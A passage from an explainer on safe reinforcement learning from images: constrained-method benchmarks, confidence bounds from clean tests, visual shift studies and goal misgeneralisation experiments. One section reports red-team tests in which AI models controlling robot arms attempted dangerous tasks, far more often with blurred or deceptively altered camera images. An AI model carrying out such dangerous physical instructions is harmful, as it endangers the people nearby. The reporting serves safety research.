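| PPO-PID | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |

The fixed penalty worked in seven of the eight environments at Level 1 but in only two at Level 3. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in every environment at the two higher levels, but its rewards were low and never the highest among the methods that stayed within the limit. P3O and FOCOPS earned higher rewards but exceeded the limit more often.

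These rankings depend partly on ordinary training settings. In a block-pushing task, narrowing PPO's clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS.

The researchers then trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel colour images at Level 1, the easiest level, using the random shifts that had worked well for DrQ. In five of the eight environments, no method learned a meaningful policy from images. Even ordinary PPO, which has no cost limit, failed in these environments, so the limit can't have been the main obstacle.

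In all five of these environments, the agent controls a jointed body, such as a humanoid or a robot arm. It must work out where each limb and any hazards are from images alone. The Solo-12 robot had an easier problem because its policy received joint readings along with depth images.

In the other three environments, a simple robot moves around an arena. Every method earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with measurements, and even less with a camera outside it. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block. Using images also made the cost limit harder to meet, especially with the outside camera, and made results vary more between runs.

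CRAX tested no methods with a world model, so its results don't contradict SafeDreamer's. SafeDreamer's main tasks also resemble the three environments where learning from images partly worked. No one has tested whether SafeDreamer could control a humanoid safely from images alone.

Comparisons between these results are less reliable when they rest on few training runs. In CRAX's tests with measurements, the margin of error on a method's final score was about 90% of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Hogewind and colleagues used three runs per task, while Huang and colleagues and Tomilin and colleagues used five. SafeDreamer's 94.3% reduction in cost is probably too large to be due to chance, but small differences between methods may not be.

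### What a clean test record shows

Passing CRAX's test doesn't mean having no accidents, because an agent can pass with violations in every episode. Suppose instead that the warehouse cart completes 128 test episodes without entering a forklift lane. If its chance of entering one is p per episode, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)¹²⁸. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.023:

(1 − 0.023)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.05

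The clean record therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% per episode. At that rate, a cart that makes 50 trips a day would enter a forklift lane more than once a day on average. The true rate could be far lower, but the test can't confirm that.

Shorter tests leave a much higher upper bound. Hogewind and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used ten episodes in each evaluation, and a clean record over ten episodes leaves a bound of about 26%. The cart would need about 3,000 clean episodes to bring the bound down to one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to bring it down to one in 10,000.

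The calculation applies to a single finished policy, so the designers need a new test if they retrain the cart. If they train many policies and keep the one with the best record, they also need to test that policy again on fresh episodes. Suppose they train 20 policies that each have a true accident rate of 2% per episode. Each has only about a 7.5% chance of completing 128 episodes without an accident, but there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so.

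The bound also assumes that the test episodes are a random sample of the situations the cart will meet in use. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with the MetaDrive driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests with an average cost of 2.2. The other vehicles started in random positions, but the road was the one SafeDreamer had trained on. Safe SLAC's test hazards had the same colours as its training hazards, so a policy that had learned to avoid blue and purple shapes would have scored as well as one that recognised hazards in some other way.

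Testing might not reveal such a shortcut either if exceptions to it are rare in the test scenes. Suppose the cart recognises forklift lanes only by their yellow paint and drives straight into any lane without it. If only one episode in 200 includes an unpainted lane, the cart has a 53% chance of completing 128 episodes without an accident. The 2.3% bound would be correct for warehouses like those in the test, where the cart's true accident rate is 0.5%. In a warehouse where all the lanes are red, the same cart could drive into one on every trip.

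## What happens when the scene looks different but the task is the same?

The cart's task is the same in a warehouse with red forklift lanes as in one with yellow lanes. The parcels, the forklifts and the cart's brakes are the same, each step in a lane still incurs a cost of 1, and only the pixels differ. The task would also stay the same with dimmer lamps, a repainted wall, boxes stacked beside the route, a smudged lens or a camera that had slipped slightly in its mount. A policy trained on a narrow range of images may not adjust to such changes, although a human driver would adjust to most of them without thinking.

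### Why a network responds to things that don't matter

Song and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term observational overfitting for when an agent fits image features that have no bearing on how the environment works. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the framework behind this idea, in which the same underlying states can produce many sets of images. Each set combines useful features with decorative ones that vary from set to set. The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's results on the sets it trained on and its expected results across the distribution of sets.

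A very simple cart shows how such a gap can arise. Its braking force should equal x, a measure of how close the next forklift lane is. It receives x and also z, the amount of yellow in the frame, and brakes with this force:

force = w₁x + w₂z

In the training warehouses, z always equals x, because the paint fills more of the frame as the lane gets closer. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give a perfect score. Suppose the random starting weights are w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The force is too low, so gradient descent raises both weights, by the same amount because x and z are equal. Training ends at 0.4 and 0.6. In a warehouse with red lanes, z is 0, and the cart brakes with 40% of the force it needs.

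Only the weights 1 and 0 would work in every warehouse. But training always changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Training could reach 1 and 0 only if the starting weights differed by exactly 1, which has zero probability when they are chosen at random.

Song and colleagues proved a related result for the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the goal is to keep a quadratic cost low using a linear rule. In the one-step version, if the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution and gradient descent minimises the training cost, a generalisation gap must exist. The proof doesn't cover deep networks that learn from camera frames, so evidence about those has to come from experiments.

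Convolutional filters can also become sensitive to lighting without a coincidence like the yellow paint. If the lamps dim and every pixel value falls by 0.4, a filter's output falls by 0.4 times the sum of its weights. If the weights add up to 2, an output of 0.8 drops to zero. A filter whose weights add up to zero would be unaffected, but if every training warehouse has the same lamps, changes in lighting never cause training errors that would move the weights toward a zero sum.

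In early experiments, researchers trained agents on a limited number of game levels and tested them on new ones from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, in 2019 and introduced Procgen, a larger set of generated games, in 2020. These and similar studies found that agents performed substantially worse on the new levels. However, as Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAGE-Bench*, a new Procgen level usually differs in both appearance and composition. An agent may therefore fail because the background is unfamiliar or because the level requires a jump it never learned to make.

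### Changing one thing at a time

KAGE-Bench separates these causes. It uses a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent must run and jump to the right. The agent receives one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, with no earlier frames, and chooses a combination of left, right and jump. It earns reward for reaching new ground and loses some for jumping, for standing still and for each time step. An episode ends only when time runs out, and it counts as a success if the agent has covered at least 490 units. A perfect run covers about 500.

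The researchers built 34 pairs of training and test scenes. The two scenes in each pair differ in a single visual setting and have the same physics and reward. Ten pairs change the background, nine apply a filter to the whole image, six add irrelevant characters or shapes, five alter the agent's own appearance, three add lighting effects, and one recolours the layout of the level.

A short formula explains why a drop within a pair must come from the images. A policy's effect on the game depends on how likely it is to take each action in each state. For a given visual setting ξ, that probability is:

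π_ξ(a | s) = sum over all images o of [ π(a | o) × O_ξ(o | s) ]

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy takes action a after image o, and O_ξ(o | s) is the probability that state s produces image o under setting ξ.

Suppose the warehouse cart is 3 metres from a forklift lane, and its policy brakes with probability 0.98 if the frame contains yellow and 0.10 if it doesn't. In the training warehouses, 95% of lanes have yellow paint, so the cart brakes with probability 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.94. In a warehouse where the lanes are painted red, the probability is 0.10. The network's weights are the same in both places, but the cart behaves differently in the same state.

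Cherepanov and colleagues proved that, for a policy without memory, running the old network on new images is equivalent to running a different state-based policy in the original environment. Neither the physics nor the reward contributes to the change in behaviour.

They trained agents with PPO and an ordinary convolutional network for 25 million steps, with ten runs per pair. At intervals, they tested each agent for 128 episodes in both the training scene and the changed one. This table shows the averages:

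| What changed | Pairs | Success in training scene | Success in changed scene | Relative drop in success | Relative drop in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filter | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Layout colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Irrelevant characters or shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
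| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

The drops are relative to the result in the training scene. When the background changed from black to random noise, for example, the success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.01, a relative drop of 98.9%. Rotating every hue by 180 degrees cut it from 0.86 to 0.01 (98.8%), and adding seven shapes that matched the agent's shape and colour cut it from 0.75 to 0.06 (92.0%).

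Some of the training scores are below 1 because a few runs never learned the game. The score of 0.90 for black backgrounds has a standard error of 0.10, which is about what nine successful runs and one complete failure would produce.

### Which changes did the damage?

The average for backgrounds combines two very different groups. Five pairs trained the agent on plain black, and success in the changed scene was between 1% and 7%. The other five trained it on three colours or on photographs, and success was between 65% and 98%. Agents that trained with a single background photograph succeeded 85% of the time with a different one, while agents that trained on black succeeded only 6% of the time across 128 images. A plain black background probably gives the network nothing to learn to ignore. With three training images, the relative drop in success disappeared.

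Irrelevant objects were often harmless too. When the agent looked like a skeleton, adding other skeletons lowered its success rate only from 0.70 to 0.69. The seven lookalike shapes lowered it far more, perhaps because a network that finds the agent by shape and colour can't distinguish it from lookalikes in a single frame.

The one layout pair most closely matches the cart's problem. Recolouring the layout from cyan to red cut success from 0.86 to 0.32, although the agent still travelled 96% as far as before.

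For comparison, Cherepanov and colleagues tested a policy that ignored the image and pressed right and jump on every step. It succeeded in 59% of episodes, while random actions never succeeded. The trained agents did much worse than this fixed policy under most of the image filters, so the altered images were misleading them.

The success rate can overstate the loss of skill. Removing all colour from the image cut success from 1.00 to 0.02, but the average distance fell by only about an eighth, from 499 to 436. The agent still got most of the way, but usually fell short of the 490 needed for success. Its return fell from −9 to −603, so it was probably jumping needlessly or getting stuck along the way. With random colour changes, success fell from 0.80 to 0.07 while the average distance rose slightly, from 407 to 421.

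The results are optimistic in another respect. To find out how well an agent could transfer at its best, the researchers recorded the best value each measure reached at any point in a training run, including in the changed scene. Someone choosing a policy for a real warehouse can't tell which point in training will give the best results in a scene nobody has seen yet, so the policy they choose would usually do worse. The best distance and the best success rate may also come from different points in the same run.

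The order of the rows in the table is less reliable than the size of the largest drops. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial with the same kind of PPO agent and included both severe and mild changes. Stronger lighting effects or weaker filters could have changed the order. The researchers describe the ranking as specific to this game and this type of agent.

They also tried several methods meant to reduce such gaps. Pasting random blocks of colour over the training images raised success in most of the hardest pairs but left large gaps, including a 97% relative drop for the rotated hues.

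Testing on a mix of familiar and new backgrounds can make the performance gap between them look smaller. In one experiment, researchers trained agents on a black background and then split the test episodes equally between black and white. An agent that succeeded in every black episode but failed in every white one would score 50%.

### When the camera moves

KAGE-Bench has no pairs in which the camera moves. Moving the camera can cause trouble even when the image looks normal, because a policy may judge distance by where things appear in the frame.

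Suppose the cart's camera is 1 metre above the floor and points straight ahead. When the edge of a lane is 2.2 metres away, it appears 24.4 degrees below the centre of the image. The cart has learned to brake when the edge reaches that position. It is travelling at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop, so it stops 20 centimetres before the edge.

Now the mount slips, and the camera tilts down by 5 degrees. Everything on the floor appears 5 degrees closer to the centre of the image, so the lane looks further away than it is. The cart is only 1.77 metres from the lane's edge when the edge reaches the point in the image where the cart learned to brake. It brakes as it did in training, but stops 23 centimetres inside the lane. The paint is still yellow and the lamps are still bright, so a person checking the frames might not notice anything wrong.

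One of the failures in KAGE-Bench suggests that such agents do rely on positions in the frame. When Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents on randomly cropped and resized images, the agents hardly learned to play. Methods that had worked well elsewhere, including DrQ, which randomly shifts the images, failed in the same way. The researchers think that moving the picture around destroyed the information the agents needed to judge gaps and time their jumps. If they are right, making an agent less vulnerable to a moved camera by training it to ignore exact positions may leave it unable to do the task.

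### A good return can hide a high cost

Whether a fall in success is dangerous depends on what the agent does instead. The warehouse cart could end up in any of these situations after a visual change, in an episode of 200 steps:

| What the cart does in the new scene | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round the forklift lanes, as in training | 1.07 | 0 |
| Stops in an empty aisle | 0 | 0 |
| Stops in a forklift lane after 20 steps | 0 | 180 |
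| Cuts through the lanes and delivers both parcels | 1.23 | 8 |

The cart that cuts through the lanes has a higher return than it did in training, so someone who recorded only return would conclude that the change of scene had done no harm. The two carts that stopped both have a return of 0, but one is harmless and the other is blocking a lane where forklifts run. Stopping can be unsafe for other machines too, such as a drone, which falls if it cuts its motors.

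KAGE-Bench shows that return and success rate can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Agents trained on a black background and tested on a noisy one had a return of about −1,979 and almost never succeeded. The policy that jumped all the time had a much worse return, about −5,000, because the game subtracts reward for each jump, but it succeeded in 59% of episodes. Safety cost is a separate measure that neither return nor success rate determines.

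The equivalence that Cherepanov and colleagues proved applies to any measure calculated from the states and actions, which includes total cost. A cost limit d in training therefore applies to one state-based policy:

J_C(π_ξ) ≤ d

Here ξ is the appearance of the training scenes. In a scene with a different appearance ξ′, the cart in effect follows a different policy, and its expected cost is J_C(π_ξ′). The constrained training problem doesn't limit this cost. The multiplier λ can't correct it either, because λ normally stops changing when training ends.

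A small loss of skill can cause a large increase in safety violations. Suppose the cart reaches ten forklift lanes on a typical trip and brakes correctly at each one with probability 0.999. It then enters at least one lane on about 1% of trips. If poor lighting lowers the probability to 0.90, that rises to 1 − 0.90¹⁰, or about 65%, of trips. Driving straight across a lane takes no extra time, so the number of parcels delivered would hardly change.

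Measuring this requires changing the scene and recording the safety cost. KAGE-Bench changes the scene but has no safety cost. The main tests of Safe SLAC, SafeDreamer and CRAX measure cost, but only in scenes that look like those in training. A combined test could train agents under a cost limit, change one visual setting at a time as KAGE-Bench does, and report both the cost and the return in each changed scene. It would also need to report how far the agents moved, since an agent that stays still can also have a low cost.

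Some of the real robots described earlier were less exposed to visual changes because their designers removed most details of appearance from the policy's input. The Solo-12 robot used depth images, which have no colour, and SkyDreamer's policy received a black-and-white mask of the gates. Using a mask shifts part of the problem to the network that produces it, which can also fail in unfamiliar light.

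### Robot arms with blurred cameras

Tests on robot arms in 2026 give some idea of how a degraded image can directly affect safety. In the RoboSpoof experiment, which the company Robocurve released in early November, researchers told an AI model to carry out a dangerous task. The model attempted it in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the camera images were blurred. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news outlet, misleadingly describes these percentages as how often robots exceeded an accepted risk threshold. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

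*ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (عرب 48, 2026) describes an experiment with five models, two each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one from Google. Each model controlled a pair of robot arms and received images from three low-resolution cameras. The experiment included five dangerous tasks, such as pouring water into a toaster. Each model tried every task 12 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 300 trials per condition.

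Given the same instruction, the models attempted the dangerous task in 81 trials with clear images and 263 with blurred ones. When the researchers altered the images so that dangerous objects looked harmless, the number rose to 291. The altered images test deliberate deception, while the blurred images are closer to what a dirty or badly focused lens might produce in ordinary use.

Unlike the warehouse cart, these general-purpose text-and-image models had not been trained to control the arms through trial and error with a safety cost. In an earlier Robocurve test, published in September, two such models received camera images and moved the arms by sending positions as software commands, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) also gave language models control of robots, including a real four-legged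 one, in *Claude plays robotics*. According to Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026), Robocurve's chief executive, Jay Chooi, said that the physical and visual setting differs considerably from the one developers originally optimised language models for.

RoboSpoof therefore can't show how often a policy trained from pixels with a cost would become unsafe under blur. It also can't give an accident rate for ordinary work, because every instruction in it was dangerous. The 300 trials per condition repeat the same five tasks with the same five models, so they represent far fewer than 300 independent situations. But the rise from 81 attempts to 263 is too large to dismiss. Blurring made the models much less likely to refrain from a dangerous task but didn't stop them from moving the arms, which fits the worry about agents that keep moving.

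The September test, which used clear images and three models, recorded both the dangerous tasks each model attempted and those it completed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 it attempted, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80. The third model, MolmoAct2, turns images and instructions directly into movements and cannot refuse in words. It completed only 6 of 71, which Robocurve attributed to a lack of ability, not caution. ČT24 points out in *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* that clumsiness often prevented harm in these trials, and that this protection will disappear as robots become more skilful.

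## Why can an agent trained on a correct reward pursue the wrong goal?

A training algorithm compares policies only by the reward they receive in the training scenes. Two policies that behave almost identically there receive almost the same reward, even if they would behave very differently in other scenes.

Suppose the warehouse cart's designers have mapped every forklift lane correctly. One possible policy avoids hazard zones, and another avoids yellow floor. Both have a cost of 0 wherever the lanes are yellow. Wherever the lanes are some other colour, the cart that avoids yellow spends 60 time steps in them. Its average cost depends on how many training scenes are like that:

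| Training scenes with lanes of another colour | Average cost of "avoid yellow" | Within the limit of 25? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 in 12 | 25 | Only just |
| Half | 30 | No |

The cost function is correct in every row. If half the scenes have lanes of another colour, "avoid yellow" exceeds the cost limit, so the multiplier λ rises and training pushes the cart towards a different policy. If only one scene in 1,000 has such lanes, the average cost of "avoid yellow" is far below the limit, so training selects between the two policies on return alone. It might even favour "avoid yellow", since cutting through a lane saves time.

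A fixed penalty does only slightly better. At 0.1 per dangerous step, "avoid hazard zones" earns an average of 0.006 more reward per episode than the other policy. There is also a 37% chance that 1,000 training episodes will include no scene that distinguishes the two policies.

### How rare the revealing scenes have to be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a theorem. It scales returns to between 0 and 1 and sorts levels by whether they distinguish a proxy goal from the true one. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal.

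Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in use. All the other levels are non-distinguishing. Real training rarely finds the very best policy, so let ε be how far below the best average return a trained policy may fall. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy with all of these properties:

- In training, its average return is within ε of the best.
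- In use, it pursues the proxy goal as well as possible.
- In use, its average return under the true goal is more than βC below the best.

To see why, take a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere, in whichever way is worst for the true goal. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a fraction β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

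For the cart, the designers would include the penalty in the reward. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy falls short by at most 0.001 in training, well within the tolerance, but by more than 0.45 in use. The basic version of the theorem lets the policy observe exactly which level it is in, so poor vision does not explain the failure.

The theorem proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it is likely. A policy that pursues the true goal everywhere is also within ε of the best, as is one that behaves perfectly in ordinary levels and spins in circles in the rare ones. The theorem does not show that training is more likely to produce "avoid yellow" than spinning in circles. Which is more likely depends on the algorithm's inductive bias (its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others), which Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model.

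Langosco and colleagues suggest that bias might favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they give feedback more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them caring more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

### The coin at the end of the level

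Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for touching a coin, which ends the episode. The researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, too many for it to rely on a few memorised routes.

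Then they moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles on its way to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

An agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often, so the coin may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and a network with memory. Over 1,000 test episodes, their agent earned almost the same average reward whether the coin was visible or not. In both studies, agents trained with more varied coin positions did much better.

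Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but a visible coin made no discernible difference.

In another test, the end wall was permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. An agent that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped there or come back, but the actual agent continued right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

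So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, with "move right" describing the actor's behaviour and "move to the wall" describing the critic's estimates. The two proxies never conflicted in training, because the episode ended when the agent touched the coin and neither network received images from beyond the wall.

The mismatch can make a critic unreliable as a safety monitor. Engineers can't conclude that the cart will avoid red lanes just because its safety critic predicts a high cost there. The actor chooses the actions, and it may have learned to respond to something else.

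### Corners, colours and keys

CoinRun needs little navigation, so Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the empty corner.

In some versions, the researchers put the cheese at a random point in a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. The agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

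In a second maze experiment, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not use position as a clue. In the test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent followed colour rather than shape, going for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

Whether this is an error depends on what the designers wanted. Training rewarded the agent for reaching yellow lines, and a yellow gem matches only the colour while a red line matches only the shape. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines. The cart's case is clearer, because a red forklift lane is hazardous whatever the cart's designers intended.

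The last experiment, Keys and Chests, rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

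Collecting keys, the proxy in this case, was a step towards the reward and probably gave more frequent feedback than opening chests. The failure is milder than in CoinRun because the agent usually just wasted time, but a similar habit could matter in a machine that collects something dangerous or expensive.

### When does behaviour count as a goal?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of a path τ through the environment. Under the "agent" explanation, the path comes from pursuing some reward R. Under the "device" explanation, it comes from following some fixed rule d:

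p_agent(τ) = sum over rewards R of [ p(τ | R) × prior(R) ]

p_device(τ) = sum over rules d of [ p(τ | d) × prior(d) ]

The prior is the weight given to each reward or rule before anyone looks at the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, it earns low reward and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its paths.

They tested the definition in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with a separate reward for reaching each accessible square. The device rules could respond only to the type of square directly in front, such as a wall or an empty square. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position were millions of times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the device explanation fit slightly better.

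The test worked, but the researchers had generated these paths themselves to illustrate each kind of behaviour. They acknowledge that choosing a sensible prior over goals is hard and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. They calculated these probabilities only in the grid, so the label for the CoinRun agent is based on judgement and on tests such as the permeable wall.

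Whether an agent counts as a device following a rule also depends on which rules are allowed. In the grid, "always go right" is one of the device rules, so an agent that runs straight to the right could count as a device. An agent that also jumps over pits and dodges enemies is harder to explain as a device, unless the allowed rules are much more complicated.

### Failures caused by following, succeeding and learning

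Shah and colleagues collected a wider range of examples. In one, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes visited the spheres first, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a policy that acted at random.

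Another research team had built this agent for a different purpose and did not design it to fail this way, although the misleading partner was deliberate. The training also included a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made following the partner easy to learn.

In Monster Gridworld, collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and colliding with a monster gives a reward of -1. Shields give no reward, but a shielded agent destroys any monster that hits it. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on long episodes collected more apples and fewer shields.

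The agent's success created the unfamiliar situation, because it had seldom encountered a world without monsters in training. Nobody had changed the environment's rules or appearance. A cart could do something similar by clearing shelved parcels that had always hidden its view of a lane.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test phase. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left standing. At first, the agent was so slow that chopping faster was always better. As it improved, it felled every tree in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a variant where the slowest regrowth rate was zero, the trees died out permanently.

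This last case stretches the term "goal misgeneralisation", since one could simply call the agent half-trained. It still matters for safety, because the correct reward fixed the agent's policy only after it had done damage. A cart that kept learning in use might have to enter many red lanes before it learned to avoid them.

### Which features an agent follows

These experiments each test one or a few shifts. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is a much larger study. Its 108 agents received images of 128 by 128 pixels and learned with PPO to reach one object in each maze, such as a red cross. Some agents were trained in one stage, and others had a second stage with a different target.

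The tests used 24 kinds of object, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. Each test maze contained two different objects, and each agent played 100 episodes with every one of the 276 possible pairs. The training mazes contained only one object, so the agents had never learned which of two to choose.

Their choices were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the chance of choosing object A over object B like this:

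P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, for instance, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. In this limited sense, the agents had consistent preferences in situations that training had left open.

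Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. A cross had the most influence of any feature, and black had the least. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in their test with a yellow gem, but they compared only one pair of objects, and their mazes and networks were different. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that a camera-based agent will always follow colour, or always follow shape.

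Agents trained on one object and then another also tended to keep pursuing features of the first, even if the second didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, training on the second object strengthened it, and the agents learned much less about that object's other features. In the same way, the yellow-detector in the simplified cart limited how much the tyre-mark filter learned.

If the cart trains first in warehouses with plain yellow lanes and then in warehouses where the lanes are yellow with black stripes, it may learn little about the stripes, because yellow is already enough to identify the lanes. Reversing the order might teach the cart something different, even though the warehouses and cost function would be the same.

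Brown and Young also tried to predict such effects. Their model represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how the rewards in each stage of training would change those preferences. The predictions fitted the agents' choices well, including for types of training sequence that Brown and Young had not used to build the model. This suggests that goal generalisation follows patterns researchers can study, at least in small mazes with simple coloured shapes.

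### What researchers found inside the networks

An agent's behaviour does not show which features of the image led to it. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a CoinRun network that was trained with PPO for about two billion steps and failed only about one level in 200. The paper used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network's internal activity raises or lowers an output, in this case the critic's estimate.

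Some of the network's features responded to coins, enemies and spinning saws. Coins usually raised its estimate and hazards usually lowered it, as they would if the network understood the game. But one frame suggests it relied on something cruder. The estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin.

To check that the hazard features affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers edited the network's weights to suppress its response to saws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of saws, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. When the researchers instead made the saws invisible to the original network, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited network must still have had other ways to detect saws.

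This kind of edit is stronger evidence than attribution because it tests how the agent behaves when one feature is changed. The researchers edited only the features for saws and for enemies moving left. Their evidence about the coin came from attribution, and they explain why attribution can be ambiguous.

Every training level ended with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. One network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, while another could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both would give the right estimate in training, but they would differ if only one of the two objects appeared. The first network's estimate would rise by 1% for either object, while the second's would rise by 3% for the coin and fall by 1% for the wall.

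In the forum post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) report running this published network on levels with the coin moved. The network ignored the coin and only ran into it by accident. Their levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position wasn't the only change. Still, a network can have a feature that detects coins, and a critic that seems to assign them value, without going after them.

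Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the cheese-finding networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5 by 5 region in the upper right. The researchers ran the network in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the upper-right corner diverged.

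The network reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes, so saying "it learned to go to the corner" is too simple. A statistical model using three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers controlled for route length, so the agent seemed drawn to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the route to it was long.

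About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded when the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases. When the replacement came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%.

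They could also steer the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 values at that point in the network. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited value. They couldn't steer it everywhere, and moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

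These results make it unlikely that the agent went to the corner simply because it couldn't detect the cheese. The network had information about both places, and the layout of the maze influenced which one the agent went to. If the cart's designers found a channel that responds to red forklift lanes, that would be encouraging, but they would still have to test whether the channel makes the cart brake.

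### Did the experiments only find what they were built to find?

One objection is that researchers created most of these failures deliberately, by choosing a clue that always accompanied the reward, training an agent, and then separating the two. Shah and colleagues accept that many of their examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice. They would like researchers to change features that never vary in training, one at a time, and count how many changes cause this kind of failure.

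They also point to two image-recognition systems that learned convenient clues nobody had planted as an experiment, though neither system controlled a machine. One, for judging skin lesions, was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. The other, for detecting pneumonia, relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the X-ray.

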